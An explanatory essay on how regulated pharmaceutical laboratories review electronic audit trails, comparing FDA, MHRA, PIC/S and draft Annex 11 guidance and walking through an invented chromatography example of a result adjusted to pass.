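# Human review of audit trails in regulated laboratories, and its limits when records outnumber readers

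## What is an audit trail, and why must somebody read it?

An audit trail is a history, kept automatically by a computer system, of who created, changed or deleted each record, when, and usually why. Laboratories that test medicines and chemicals have to keep one because their results decide whether a batch of tablets goes on sale or a chemical counts as safe, and because people can alter an electronic result without leaving a visible mark. In an audit trail review, a person reads the trail alongside the result it belongs to, decides whether to trust that result, and documents the review.

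Software produces audit trail entries faster than people can read them. In *Why Is My Application's Audit Trail Rubbish?*, a column on laboratory software, McDowall (2017) described reviewers searching through masses of entries for the occasional find. He ranked this review a close second to statistical analysis among the most sleep-inducing and error-prone laboratory tasks. He was joking, though probably only in part. Laboratories have had this problem since the 1990s, and people who check research done by AI agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps, with tools such as code and web access) now face a similar one.

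### The rules and the people who enforce them

GxP is the name for the good-practice rules on medicines and chemicals, and the "x" stands for the field. Good laboratory practice (GLP) covers safety studies, good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers manufacturing, and good clinical practice (GCP) covers clinical trials. Most of what follows concerns GMP, where a laboratory tests each batch of a medicine before the firm sells it.

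After an analyst runs such a test, two checks take place before the product can reach a patient. In second-person review, another qualified person goes over the analyst's work before anyone uses the result. Then the quality unit, which has authority to approve or reject the firm's products and procedures, decides what happens to the batch.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) send inspectors to check the work of laboratory reviewers. The inspectors read records on site and write down the faults they see, which are called inspection findings. FDA inspectors list their findings on Form 483, and serious ones can lead to a public warning letter.

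### Raw data, metadata and the entries in a trail

Raw data are the original, unprocessed output of a measurement, and they mean little by themselves. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a set of questions and answers for manufacturers, gives the example of the number 23. Without the unit "mg", a reader cannot tell what 23 means for the product. The unit is metadata, as are the time of the measurement, the operator's identity, and the instrument and its settings. FDA also counts the audit trail as metadata and defines it as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that lets a reader reconstruct how another record was created, changed or deleted.

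Some trails follow the data (results, processing settings) and others follow the system (attempts to log in, to rename a file, to delete one). For a single change to a result, McDowall expects the entry to hold:

- the date and time, in an unambiguous format and with the time zone if the firm works in several countries;
- the name of the user, since a bare login code sends the reader off to find a second list;
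- the action, in plain words and not in system messages;
- the old value and the new value;
- the reason for the change.

*Content of an Audit Trail / Must an Audit Trail be printable?*, in which industry experts and inspectors answer questions about the European rules, describes much the same core content: who changed what, when and how, with the original value preserved.

The old value is the most useful part of an audit trail entry. A reviewer who reads only "result edited, 14:33" knows just that a result was changed and when. If the log also holds the figure from before the edit, the reviewer can ask whether the edit changed the decision about the batch.

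### An invented example: 94.2% becomes 95.3%

Everything in this example is made up, including the analyst. A laboratory measures how much active ingredient a batch of tablets contains, and the batch passes if the answer is at least 95.0% of the amount on the label. The method is high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). A pump pushes the dissolved tablet through a packed column, the ingredients come out at different times, and a detector draws a curve with a peak for each. The area under the peak is proportional to the quantity, so the analyst compares it with the area from a reference solution of known strength:

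result = (sample peak area ÷ reference peak area) × 100%

Say the reference gives 1,000,000 units of area and the sample 942,000. The result is 94.2%, and the batch fails.

The detector signal is never exactly zero, so the software separates the peak from the background by drawing a line under the peak, called the baseline, and counting only the area above it. An analyst can redraw that line by hand. If the new line is slightly lower, the area grows, here to 953,000 units, which raises the result to 95.3% and the batch passes.

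The analyst's change to the baseline is too small for anyone to see on a printed page. If we approximate the peak as a triangle of height *h* and width *w*, its area is *hw*/2. Lowering the baseline by *d* adds roughly *dw*, which is a fraction 2*d*/*h* of the original area. The analyst needs to add 11,000 units to the original 942,000, or about 1.2%, so *d* is about 0.6% of the peak's height.

The trail for this sample might look as follows.

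| Time | Who | What | Old value | New value | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | K. Berg | Injected sample 7, saved raw data | none | new data file | none |
| 14:26 | K. Berg | Ran automatic processing | none | 94.2% | none |
| 14:33 | K. Berg | Redrew baseline by hand, recalculated | 94.2% | 95.3% | "Baseline corrected" |
| 14:35 | K. Berg | Printed report | none | 95.3% | none |

The printout has one curve and one number, 95.3%. Only the trail has both numbers.

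These entries could have an innocent explanation. An air bubble or a slow drift in the detector may have disturbed the signal just before the peak, so that the software anchored its baseline on top of the disturbance and missed the foot of the peak. Berg may then have seen this and fixed it as the laboratory's written procedure allows. If so, the 94.2% result was wrong, and rejecting the batch would have been a mistake.

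In the dishonest story, the software's line was correct. Berg saw a failing result, knew it would trigger an investigation, and moved the line until the result was above 95.0%.

The four entries are the same in both stories. "Baseline corrected" fits either one, and so does the seven-minute gap, because in both Berg has already seen the failing figure. To tell the stories apart, the reviewer has to open the stored signal and look for the disturbance, find out whether the procedure permits redrawing the baseline by hand, and check whether the reference solution and the other samples in the run got the same treatment or only the failing one did. The trail can prompt these questions, but a person who knows some chromatography has to ask them.

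FDA treats this as a real risk. In its guidance, it notes that software may let a user move the baseline so that peaks appear smaller or larger, and that most analyses should not regularly need reprocessing. A laboratory that does reprocess must follow a written procedure and keep every result for review, including the ones it does not use. Even if an investigation shows that a result was invalid, the laboratory must keep the original result in the file that goes to the quality unit, along with the report explaining why it is invalid.

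### Why the printout is not enough

MHRA's *Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post on its inspectors' blog, gives the general reason, which is that whoever prepares a report influences which data appear and how they look. Reviewers who read only paper copies, or "flat" files such as PDFs, are therefore unlikely to detect anomalies, even when the report comes from a validated system. The post also warns that annotation tools in laboratory software, which it calls "electronic correction fluid", can change a report's appearance and may leave no visible trail.

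Something like the invented example really happened at Able Laboratories, a maker of generic medicines in New Jersey. By McDowall's account, its analysts got batches through by copying and pasting data, altering sample weights and moving baselines by large amounts. FDA had inspected the company several times and noticed nothing suspicious, because the inspectors concentrated on paper records and reports. Then a whistle-blower at the firm alerted the agency. In the first item on the 2005 Form 483, FDA faulted the quality unit for failing to review electronic data before releasing batches and failing to review the audit trails in its data system.

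So neither Able's own reviewers nor, for some years, the government's inspectors read the evidence on the firm's computers. One case cannot show how common this was, but it shows that an audit trail can exist without doing any good.

### From keeping a trail to reading it

The duty to keep an audit trail and the duty to read it entered the rules separately.

In paper records, an analyst corrected a mistake by crossing it out so that the original entry stayed legible, which was enough for a reviewer to see the change. Pharmaceutical firms wanted to stop using paper, and in 1991 they met with FDA to discuss how to do so under the GMP rules. This led to 21 CFR Part 11 in 1997. Huber (2005) notes in *21 CFR 11 Overview of the Final Document and its New Scope* that the regulation applies across GLP, GCP and GMP.

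FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) explains the reasoning behind the rule. The screen shows a temporary view assembled from a database, and somebody can change the underlying entries without leaving evidence, destroying the originals in the process. The agency accepted that most people have no wish to falsify records, but in its experience some do, particularly where falsifying is easy and detection unlikely. It therefore required the computer to write the trail outside the operator's control, since letting operators write or edit it would defeat its purpose.

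FDA also first proposed logging every operation that writes to a file, but companies objected that this would include temporary files and memory buffers. FDA narrowed the requirement to operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. If an operator types a lot number and backspaces before saving, the backspace is not logged, but a correction made after saving is. Other commenters wanted to limit the trail to critical operations, or to changes meant as updates. FDA refused, arguing that a falsification can be disguised as an update. It did not require a reason for each change, because other regulations already required one where it was needed. McDowall points out that the US rules for GLP require a reason but the US rules for GMP do not, although FDA has since recommended that laboratories document a justification for reprocessing.

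The rule's current text is similar. It appears as *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. A firm must use secure, time-stamped trails and must not let changes obscure earlier entries. It must also keep the trail for at least as long as the record and make it available for the agency to review and copy. The paragraph does not require anyone at the firm to read the trail.

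That omission is strange given FDA's own argument. If people falsify records when they think detection is unlikely, a log that nobody reads does little to deter them. The log can still be read later, and the thought of a future inspection may deter some people, but the requirement to review it had to come from another rule. For Able, FDA relied on an older GMP rule about second-person review of laboratory records. McDowall adds that inspectors have rarely cited Part 11 since 2002 because they cite those older rules instead. Companies meanwhile complained about the burden, and a later FDA guidance on the scope of Part 11 lists audit trails among the requirements that had raised concerns about cost.

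In 1991, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation, a body of national inspectorates, wrote requirements for computer systems. Pharmaceutical Technology recounts that these became Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guide a year later. An archived early version from PIC/S, the body's successor, already mentioned an "audit trail", a complete record of entries and amendments, but only as something to consider. The Able fraud influenced a revision of the annex, which came into operation in June 2011.

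Under Clause 9 of the European Commission's *Annex 11*, firms should consider, on the basis of a risk assessment, building in a system-generated record of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. They should document the reason for each change or deletion, and the trails need to be available in a generally intelligible form and "regularly reviewed". The clause does not specify who should review them or how often, and regulators now address both questions at length in later guidance. Technology Networks' *Draft Annex 11 Revision* describes a much longer draft revision that followed in July 2025. In 2026, GMP Publishing reported that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on the draft but had not yet reviewed them in detail.

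### What no trail can contain

Some weaknesses of audit trails are design faults. McDowall lists software that lets users switch the trail off, and older programs that stored the trail inside the data file, so that deleting the file also removed the evidence of its deletion. Better software fixes both problems by running the trail from installation onwards and storing it in a protected database.

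Better software cannot make up for a record that was never created. When FDA was drafting Part 11, one commenter asked whether systems should be able to detect that electronic records are missing. FDA saw no need to require this, because the audit trail would capture an operator's action to delete a record. That reasoning holds for deletions, which are events inside the system, but a test that the analyst never entered produces no event for the software to log.

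Suppose Berg first runs the tablets from sample 7 on an instrument that isn't connected to the official system, gets 94.2%, and writes the figure on a scrap of paper. Berg then prepares fresh solutions from other tablets until one gives 95.3%, and enters only that result. FDA calls this testing into compliance. The official trail now has a single injection, one automatic calculation and no redrawn baseline, and it looks cleaner than the trail of the honest analyst who corrected for an air bubble.

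A reader of the MHRA post described the reverse, a client's laboratory where the records might be complete and the tests never performed. David Churchward, replying for the inspectorate, thought that checking the raw data and their metadata, and reconciling materials, should detect it. Reconciling materials means comparing tablets received with tablets used, and solutions prepared with injections recorded. Paper laboratories have long done something similar with bound notebooks, whose numbered pages reveal when one is missing. In Berg's case, a count would have shown that the sample store issued forty tablets and the test records accounted for twenty, but a reviewer who had only the audit trail would have had no reason to count.

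## What do regulators ask the reviewer to do?

Part 11 required firms to keep an audit trail but not to have anyone read it. Regulators have since asked for review, mostly through guidance, but they differ on who should read the trail, which entries need attention, how soon they should be read, and what proof of review the reader should leave.

### Which texts are law

For medicines sold in the United States, the binding GMP rules are in Part 211 of the federal regulations. A second person must review original laboratory records, and the quality unit must review and approve all production and control records. In its 2018 questions and answers, FDA counts audit trails among those production and control records, so on its reading the law already requires their review. Most of what FDA adds about how to do the review is advice. The agency explains that "should" in its guidance means recommended,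 not required, and it lets a firm take another approach that satisfies the regulations.

Britain's MHRA has withdrawn its *GMP Data Integrity Definitions and Guidance for Industry* (2015), which covered only manufacturing, and replaced it with *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), which covers all the good-practice fields. When announcing the new guidance, MHRA (2018) said it had received more than 1,300 comments from industry and from trade and professional groups. MHRA describes the document as its interpretation of existing requirements and the minimum it expects, so a firm that ignores it doesn't directly break the law but should be ready to explain why.

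Inspectors in many countries also share a manual, PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021). PIC/S states that the manual is not legally enforceable, so an inspector who finds a fault should tie it to national legislation or to PIC/S's separate guides to good practice. Inspectors can cite a firm against Annex 11, although it is a guideline, because it is part of the GMP guide.

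GLP and GCP have their own texts. For GLP, the OECD issued an advisory document on data integrity in September 2021. That month, MHRA added a note to its *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018) giving the OECD document precedence in British GLP laboratories, because the UK belongs to the OECD's system for the mutual acceptance of safety data. MHRA's guidance still supplements the OECD document there, mainly with advice on organisational culture. Clinical trials follow an international GCP standard, ICH E6, whose third revision dates from 2025. In a post on how its own guidance applies to trials, MHRA (2019) left it to each trial's risk assessment to determine whether an audit trail review is needed and how extensive it should be.

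The table compares the GMP texts, with MHRA's 2018 guidance standing for the other fields too.

| Text | Who reviews | What | When | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With CGMP* (2016), a draft | Whoever reviews the rest of the record | Changes to critical data | With each record, before its final approval | Actions traceable to one person |
| FDA, final version, 2018 | Whoever reviews the rest of the record; for some activities, a direct supervisor | Changes to any data in the record | As often as the regulations require for the data; otherwise by risk assessment | Review traceable to one person; its reliability "proven" |
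| MHRA, 2015 | Usually the department that produced the data; quality assurance reads a sample | Entries relevant to GMP | During routine data review | Evidence that the review took place |
| MHRA, 2018 | People with enough knowledge and system access | Entries relevant to GxP | During routine data review, if a risk assessment calls for it | Statement of whether issues were found, date, signature |
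| PIC/S, 2021 | The department that produced the data; the quality unit verifies where necessary | Critical trails first | Critical trails before, for example, batch release; others at set intervals | A record of each review, open to inspectors |
| European Commission, draft Annex 11, 2025 | People not directly involved in the work | Entries chosen by risk, with the reasons for changes | Before batch release, unless the firm can justify a delay | Record of actions taken and of anything investigated |

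### FDA ties the trail to its data

FDA changed its recommendation on when to review audit trails between the draft and the final version. The draft recommended reviewing changes to critical data with each record and gave four examples: the change history of finished product test results, and changes to the order in which an instrument runs samples, to sample identification, and to critical process parameters. It also recommended further reviews on a schedule based on the system's complexity and what the firm used it for.

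The final version has neither the list nor the word "critical". Where a regulation sets the time for reviewing data, FDA expects people to review the audit trail at the same time. FDA's two examples come from Part 211, which requires data review after each significant step in making, processing, packing or holding a product, and again before a batch is released. Where no regulation sets a time, the firm should choose one based on what it knows about its processes and a risk assessment that covers how critical the data are, which controls protect them, and how they affect the product.

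In the invented case from the previous section, Berg's 95.3% helps decide whether the tablets go on sale, so somebody has to read the 14:33 entry before the sale. Nobody first has to settle whether moving a baseline is a "critical" change. The draft wording was weaker because a firm could have argued about which of its data were critical and read less.

FDA also says a firm may set the review frequency by risk for some trails, such as logs of an instrument's operating status, communications and alerts. This is generally sensible, because most such entries have no bearing on any result. But if the air bubble in Berg's innocent story was real, it might have disturbed the pump's pressure shortly after 14:02, and the instrument might have logged an alert. That alert would support Berg more than any other record in the laboratory, and the firm may not have scheduled it for review until next month.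 FDA's advice doesn't stop a reviewer from opening the log early, but the reviewer would need to have a doubt already and know that the log exists.

### MHRA leaves the amount of reading to a risk assessment

In 2015 MHRA told manufacturers and laboratories to match their effort to the risk to product quality and to balance it against other demands on quality assurance. It did not expect them to take "a forensic approach to data checking on a routine basis". It repeated the point in a post that August and kept almost the same sentence in its 2018 guidance.

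MHRA doesn't define "forensic". PIC/S uses the word for the expertise an inspection may need after someone finds significant weaknesses in a firm's data, which suggests the contrast MHRA intends. A forensic examiner has a reason for suspicion and tries to reconstruct everything that happened on a machine, whereas a routine reviewer checks a result that is probably fine for signs that something is wrong, with perhaps thirty more results waiting.

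MHRA's guidance made the duty to review audit trails more conditional between 2015 and 2018. In 2015, MHRA wrote that audit trail review should be part of routine data review, and that data review "must" cover metadata, including the trail. In 2018, it wrote that routine data review should include a documented audit trail review where a risk assessment determines that one is needed. A firm could treat this as permission to read less, but it would need to defend that choice, because MHRA expects firms to document their system and the reasoning behind it.

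MHRA says the assessment should consider how much a piece of data influences a decision about quality, safety or efficacy, how easily somebody could delete, change or omit it without permission, and whether anyone would notice. Complex processes with open-ended, subjective outcomes carry more risk than simple, well-defined ones. A chromatogram with a hand-drawn baseline is high-risk by all of these measures. MHRA accepts less checking of lower-impact data if changing them would take high-level system access or specialist software. It also warns firms not to overlook instruments that only seem simple, such as a stand-alone spectrophotometer (which measures how much light a sample absorbs), where a user may be able to repeat a test until it gives the result they want.

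Risk-based review is circular in a way that none of the regulators seems to address. PIC/S defines the risk to data as the opportunity to alter or delete them combined with the likelihood that the firm's routine review would reveal such changes. The firm uses this risk to decide how much to review, but the risk depends partly on how well the review works. A firm that believes its reviewers catch nearly everything will score its risk as low, and can then justify reading less.

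Some invented numbers show how much depends on that belief. Write *N* for the number of results a laboratory reports in a year, *p* for the prevalence of faults (the share of records that contain one) and *h* for the hit rate (the share of real faults that a reader notices). If somebody reads every trail, the number of faults that get past review is

missed faults = *N* × *p* × (1 − *h*)

If a firm produces 10,000 results a year and one in a thousand has a fault, there are 10 faults. A firm that assumes its reviewers catch 90% of faults expects to miss one. If they actually catch 30%, it misses seven. Neither the risk assessment nor the firm's records would show that the assumption was wrong, because nobody records the faults that reviewers miss.

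FDA comes closest to asking about *h*. It writes that a firm's approach to audit trail review should ensure that the reliability of the review is "proven", but leaves the firm to decide how to prove it and what counts as proof.

### What the reviewer looks for and signs

Under all these texts, the reviewer may skip much of the audit trail. MHRA does not expect a review to cover every system activity, such as logging on and off or keystrokes. PIC/S adds that if permission settings stop users from changing certain data, a firm may not need to examine the related trails in detail. In Berg's laboratory, the firm could have blocked analysts from redrawing baselines, which would have prevented the 14:33 entry. Somebody would still have to deal with air bubbles, but far fewer people could move a baseline, so there would be far fewer entries to check.

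For the entries that remain, MHRA suggests three questions about each set of data:

- Is this the only data generated as part of the activity?
- Did people generate and maintain it correctly?
- Are there signs of unauthorised changes?

A reviewer can readily answer the last of these questions from an audit trail. The first is harder, as the case of the unrecorded test showed, because the trail attached to one result may be flawless while a second result exists elsewhere. In its August 2015 post, MHRA described a recurring example. Before a long run of samples, an analyst injects a "trial" to check that the instrument is stable, but uses a sample of the product itself. If the analyst dislikes the result, it is discarded or filed separately from the others.

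MHRA accepts that checking an instrument before a long run may be reasonable if management agrees to the practice, a written procedure covers it, and the laboratory reports all the data. The analyst should inject an independent, well-characterised sample or standard, never the batch under test. Although MHRA doesn't want routine forensic review, it does want sample runs reconciled periodically to confirm that nobody has hidden a trial run.

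MHRA also wants it to be visible when somebody has processed the same data several times with different settings, so that a reviewer can rule out a search for a better number. Suppose Berg had redrawn the baseline three times and got 94.6%, then 94.9%, then 95.3%. Each change alone looks like a small correction, but the results rise each time and end just above the limit, so a reviewer should want an explanation.

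PIC/S is the most specific about instructions for reviewers. It expects the firm to have a written procedure for audit trail review that covers the steps to follow, including the warning signs to look for and the searches to run, and what happens if a review finds something serious. An inspector can then compare the procedure with the firm's review records.

Regulators mostly ask for a document as proof of the review. In 2015 MHRA asked for "evidence" of it, and by 2018 it wanted a positive statement of whether the reviewer found issues, with the date and the reviewer's signature. FDA allows laboratories to use a shared read-only login to view data, but a second-person review done under a shared login doesn't meet the regulations, because nobody can tell who did it.

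The positive statement is better than a tick alone. A reviewer who signs "no issues found" over an obvious problem has made a false claim under their name, and knowing this probably makes some people look harder. But the statement reads the same whether the reviewer spent forty minutes on the trail or none. It is evidence that the review happened, but an inspector can learn rather little from it about whether the reviewer would have noticed a fault.

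### The draft Annex 11

The July 2025 draft revision of Annex 11 is much more detailed. *Annex 11 Draft* (2025) reports that industry could comment until 7 October and that final versions were planned from 2026. The clauses below may therefore change. Until the revision is final, the 2011 annex applies, which calls only for regular review.

Under the draft, audit trails would be large. The European Commission wants systems to log all manual user interactions, including changes to settings and access rights, acknowledged alarms and electronic signatures. When a user changes a value, the system should ask for the reason and store it. Clauses 12.4 to 12.8 cover how people should deal with all these records.

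Under clause 12.4, the software should let all users sort and search the trail by who, what, when and why, or export it to a tool that can. A reviewer can then list every manual baseline change in a month instead of scrolling through a day's entries in time order. A later clause rules out flat, locked files as electronic copies for the same reason.

Clause 12.5 calls for a documented procedure for each system or type of system, setting out who reviews, what they review and when. It encourages using tools to help with the review. If a review finds a significant variation from what the firm expected, the firm should investigate it fully and record it.

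Clause 12.6, on independence, gets its own discussion below.

Clause 12.7 contains an unusual admission for a regulatory text, that reviewing every entry in a trail "may not be effective". Firms should target their reviews by risk and adapt them to local manufacturing processes. Reviewers should look for repeated activities, errors, omissions, unauthorised process deviations and loss of data integrity, among other things. Verifying the reason for each change should be a key part of the review.

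By using the word "effective", the drafters question whether complete reading works, rather than whether it is too expensive. They give no evidence either way in the clause. Their doubt is plausible, because a reader who goes through thousands of harmless entries may well stop noticing the harmful one. But a targeted review can only find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to target, so it matters a great deal who chooses the targets. The drafters don't discuss this limit.

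Requiring reviewers to verify reasons would also add work, though probably useful work. In the invented trail, the reason given for the change was "Baseline corrected", which only restates the action. A reviewer who follows clause 12.7 cannot simply accept that, and checking it takes longer than reading the entry. Reading fewer entries could free up the time needed, if the firm uses it for checking.

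Under clause 12.8, the review should take place before batch release, unless the firm can justify the risk of detecting an unwarranted change later. FDA's answer doesn't offer European firms' exception for release data, because it has the trail reviewed with the data. A manufacturer that sells in both markets would presumably follow FDA, since a review done before release satisfies both regulators. The draft would also require any review with a direct impact on release to be available to the Qualified Person, who certifies batches in the EU, when that person decides on the batch.

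### Who counts as independent

*Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, by the consultancy ProPharma, summarises the draft as requiring independent personnel. The draft's own wording in clause 12.6 is a little softer, calling for reviewers "not directly involved in the activities covered by the review" and adding "a peer review" in brackets.

This can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading excludes Berg and anyone who helped with the run, so the chemist at the next bench could do the review. The broad reading also excludes the supervisor who assigned the work and needs the batch out by Friday, and perhaps everyone else in the laboratory. The word "peer" supports the narrow reading, but the clause's title, "Independent review", supports the broad one.

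Earlier guidance assigned the review to people close to the work. In 2015, MHRA expected the department that generated the data to do it in most cases. PIC/S wrote in 2021 that somebody should "independently" review critical trails, then that the originating department should perform this review. PIC/S evidently took independence to mean that the reviewer was not the person who did the work, but could be a colleague. FDA lets a direct supervisor review some activities, although the quality unit must still review and approve production and control records.

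The objection to moving the reviewer further away is that they would know less about the work. Telling an honest baseline correction from a dishonest one took someone who could recognise an air bubble in a signal. An auditor from another building may only be able to confirm that Berg filled in the reason field. A small laboratory whose two chemists work together on everything would have nobody left to do the review. FDA's 2016 draft made allowances for such firms on a related question. Where one employee had to be both system administrator and author of the records, it recommended that a second person check settings and content or, if nobody else was available, that the employee recheck their own work. The final version omits this advice.

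Closeness also has disadvantages. A colleague may be Berg's friend, may have learned the same shortcuts from the same supervisor, or may expect Berg to review their trail tomorrow. When a whole department is under pressure to release batches, a reviewer who works there feels it too.

The objection is right about knowledge, but it applies mostly to the wide reading of "peer". If the word means a qualified colleague who did not work on the run, clause 12.6 requires little more than the second-person review that US laboratories already have to do. Firms in real difficulty could also use clause 2.3 of the same draft, which permits alternative practices if the firm has proven and documented that they give the same or a higher level of control. A two-person laboratory would find that hard to prove, because it would need some way to measure how well its reviews detect faults.

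Adding a second reader would address the worry about closeness better than choosing a more distant first reader. MHRA's 2015 guidance had the laboratory read the trails as part of its routine work, while quality assurance read a sample during self-inspection. PIC/S kept this arrangement and asked for both random and targeted samples. The first reader then knows the chemistry, and the second, who has less to lose if a batch fails, can check whether the first is doing the job. The draft's section on audit trails has no second reading, but elsewhere the draft calls for internal audits and for periodic reviews of each system that cover how people conducted audit trail reviews and what they did about the results. If clause 12.6 also required the sample, the first reader's independence would matter much less.

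## How is one trail read, and how much time does it take?

The reviewer has to open the records in a chromatography data system (CDS), the software that runs HPLC instruments, stores their signals and calculates results. Most of these systems keep several logs, so a reviewer who opens only the one labelled "audit trail" can miss entries that affect the result.

### Where the entries are

Empower, a CDS made by the instrument company Waters, spreads its entries over at least six places. Waters' training slides, *Review and Approve Results in Empower Data, Meta Data and Audit Trails* (2013), and its later white paper, *Empower Software Audit Trails and Logs*, describe these places. A project is roughly a folder for related work, and a sample set is one run of the instrument, with a list of vials and whatever the analyst typed about each.

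| Log | What it holds | What a reader can ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| System audit trail | Logins and refused logins, user rights, system policies, archiving | Did somebody gain rights they shouldn't have? |
| Project audit trail | An overview of all activity in one project, including deletions and signatures | What happened to these data, and in what order? |
| Sample and sample set histories | Changes to names, weights, dilutions and the like | Did the analyst alter a figure that feeds the calculation? |
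| Method histories | Every version of the instrument and processing settings | Did the settings change, and within permitted limits? |
| Acquisition and injection logs | Changes made at the instrument during a run | Did anyone intervene while the samples were running? |
| Result audit trail | Links from a result to its raw data, methods and reference solutions | Where did this number come from, and did anyone adjust it by hand? |

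The second-person reviewer does not normally review the system audit trail. McDowall, in a walk-through for LCGC North America, argues that quality assurance should check logins, new accounts and configuration changes in a separate audit. Many reviewers probably couldn't open this trail anyway, since Waters' *Audit Trails in Empower* notes that a user needs a special privilege to view it. According to Technology Networks' *Audit Trail Requirements for a Digitalized Regulated Laboratory*, the people who periodically review such a trail do checks such as comparing the list of active users with the people who should have access, and tracing each configuration change back to an approved request.

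Other manufacturers divide their logs differently. Agilent's *Audit trails in Data Analysis* says that OpenLab software has one trail for the sequence of vials, one for each injection, one for the whole set of results and one for the processing method. SCIEX stores workstation events and project events in separate locations (SCIEX, 2026). A reviewer who knows one product therefore has to learn the next almost from the beginning. Technology Networks recommends a separate written procedure for each system, under one general procedure for second-person review.

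### From the injection list to the signature

Suppose a run has 24 injections: one blank (solvent with no medicine in it), five of the reference solution and eighteen of tablet samples. The run is invented, but the steps come from the Waters documents, McDowall's articles and LCGC North America's *Data Integrity in the Chromatography Laboratory, Part V* (2018), by Mark Newton and McDowall. Regulators leave the order of the steps to the firm's own procedure. A sensible order would be:

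1. Find the run and check that it is complete. The reviewer looks up the project and the result's identification number, then compares the list of injections with what the analyst was supposed to run. Newton and McDowall expect the analyst to hand over aborted, rejected and voided runs too, with the reasons for excluding them. The reviewer may need instructions for retrieving these from the CDS.
2. Look at all 24 chromatograms on screen. McDowall allows no exceptions here, even when the software reports that nobody changed anything. The reviewer can overlay the curves, which makes a peak with an odd shape easier to spot.
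3. Look for manual work and repeated processing. Empower's results table has a column for manual processing and another for the number of results calculated from the same signal. Three results from one signal mean that somebody processed it three times.
4. Compare the current result with the ones it replaced. The areas, the amounts and the times at which the peaks came out should differ only where the analyst's reason would lead one to expect it.
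5. Check the typed-in values. If anyone has altered a sample's details, Empower flags the sample permanently, and its history gives the old value, the new value, the user, the time and the reason.
6. Compare the method versions. Empower can set two versions side by side and highlight the differences, which the reviewer checks against the changes that the laboratory's procedure permits. The acquisition log shows whether someone also adjusted the instrument during the run.
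7. Check the records outside the CDS. Newton and McDowall describe a reviewer who finds the logbook of the pipette used for a sample and verifies that it was in calibration that day.

Step 5 matters because a changed weight can do the same work as a redrawn baseline. Say the software divides the measured quantity of medicine by the weight of tablet powder that the analyst typed in. The analyst first enters 100.0 mg and the result is 94.2%, a fail. The analyst then corrects the weight to 98.9 mg, and the result becomes

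94.2% × 100.0 ÷ 98.9 = 95.2%

which passes. Every curve looks exactly as it did before. In Empower the old result stays as it was and the analyst has to process the data again, so the reviewer should see two results and a flag. But the CDS cannot settle which weight is right. For that the reviewer needs the balance's own record. If it reads 98.9 mg, the analyst fixed a typing error, and if it reads 100.0 mg, the reviewer has a serious question to ask.

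Gaps in Empower's record numbers can be harmless. Empower numbers records within each project, and according to Waters' slides, different kinds of objects share the same numbering. Numbers missing from the raw data belong to injections and vials, and numbers missing from the results belong to calibration curves. A reviewer who doesn't know this might suspect that someone deleted a result, and will either question the analyst needlessly or, after a few false alarms, stop looking at gaps.

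In Pharmaceutical Technology's *A Harmonized Approach to Performing a Risk-Based Audit Trail Review* (2022), a working group of pharmaceutical companies listed eight findings that should send the reviewer to the analyst. Four repeat examples that FDA put in its 2016 draft guidance and dropped from the final version. The others are changes to test parameters, changes to processing parameters, deleted data, and repeated analysis or reprocessing without justification. The group wants each typed comment to give the scientific rationale for the change. It also wants a justification for the delay if the analyst wrote the comment long after the change.

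Experienced reviewers also use less definite signs. Newton and McDowall say that someone who has performed the method for a long time can tell from the timing that an analyst was rushing or struggling. Neither is a fault in itself, but either seems a good reason to read the rest of the run more slowly.

### Recording that somebody read it

The reviewer then has to document the review, and most laboratory software gives little help with this. McDowall wrote in 2017 that most spectroscopy applications had no function for marking audit trail entries as reviewed, and Technology Networks still calls this a major failing of audit trail design. OpenLab is an exception, showing saved entries in purple until somebody reviews them and in grey afterwards.

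Without such a function, laboratories mostly rely on a written procedure stating that a reviewer who signs the result has also reviewed the relevant audit trail entries. Some laboratories add a checklist. Feuerhelm, Kwiatkowski, Opitz and colleagues (2025) advise in *Executing the Audit Trail Review* that the checklist name every data field to be reviewed. The reviewer comments on the checklist and signs it, and it then goes to the Qualified Person who decides on the batch. These experts, some of them inspectors, think one reviewer is enough and see no need for quality assurance to take part.

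Empower also offers an option that looks stricter. The laboratory builds a report containing the results, methods and audit trails, and the sign-off button stays disabled until the software has displayed every page. This stops a reviewer from signing a report without opening it, but the reviewer can still page through forty screens in forty seconds. In the same slides, Waters asks whether a person who looked at a page actually saw anything irregular on it.

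Some auditors insist that laboratories print the entries and sign the paper. McDowall tells laboratories to resist this because no regulation requires it. In a white paper, Waters goes further and calls it unreasonable to demand evidence of exactly which records a reviewer opened, because that would amount to an audit trail of the audit trail review and might require keystroke tracking or video recordings. The objection is fair about the burden, but a firm that stores only a signature loses the easiest way to find out how long its reviews take.

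### What makes a trail hard to read

Important entries are mixed in with unimportant ones. A system with a single trail puts every analysis, login and configuration change into what McDowall calls "one huge dustbin". Waters concedes that audit trails are often logs of all activity, kept for compliance and not designed for easy review. In its slides, Waters quotes somebody who had switched on "audit trails of everything".

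Keeping separate trails for system and data events helps, but the data trail still contains many routine entries. OpenLab logs every save, even if the user changed nothing. It also files all processing under the category "Reprocessing", including the ordinary first calculation. A reviewer who looks there for second attempts at a result will find an entry for every injection in the run.

Wording also makes some trails hard to read. McDowall blames the system messages in some trails on developers who don't understand the regulations. In some chromatography systems, the code "BB" beside a peak means that the software placed both ends of the baseline, and "Bb" means that a person placed the trailing end. A reviewer looking for manual changes therefore has to check whether the letters are capital or small on each peak of each chromatogram, which McDowall considers very tedious.

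The reason for a change is often the least informative part of an entry. Empower can run its trail in a silent mode without prompting for a reason, or it can prompt for one as free text or from a fixed list. McDowall prefers the list because it saves typing and makes the reasons consistent. Consistent reasons are also easier to filter. I find this less convincing for changes to results than for routine corrections, because a list lets an analyst justify a moved baseline with one click, without thinking about the chromatogram.

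The working group instead asks for a scientific rationale, but it notes that some systems limit the length of a comment, so the real explanation may be in another document.

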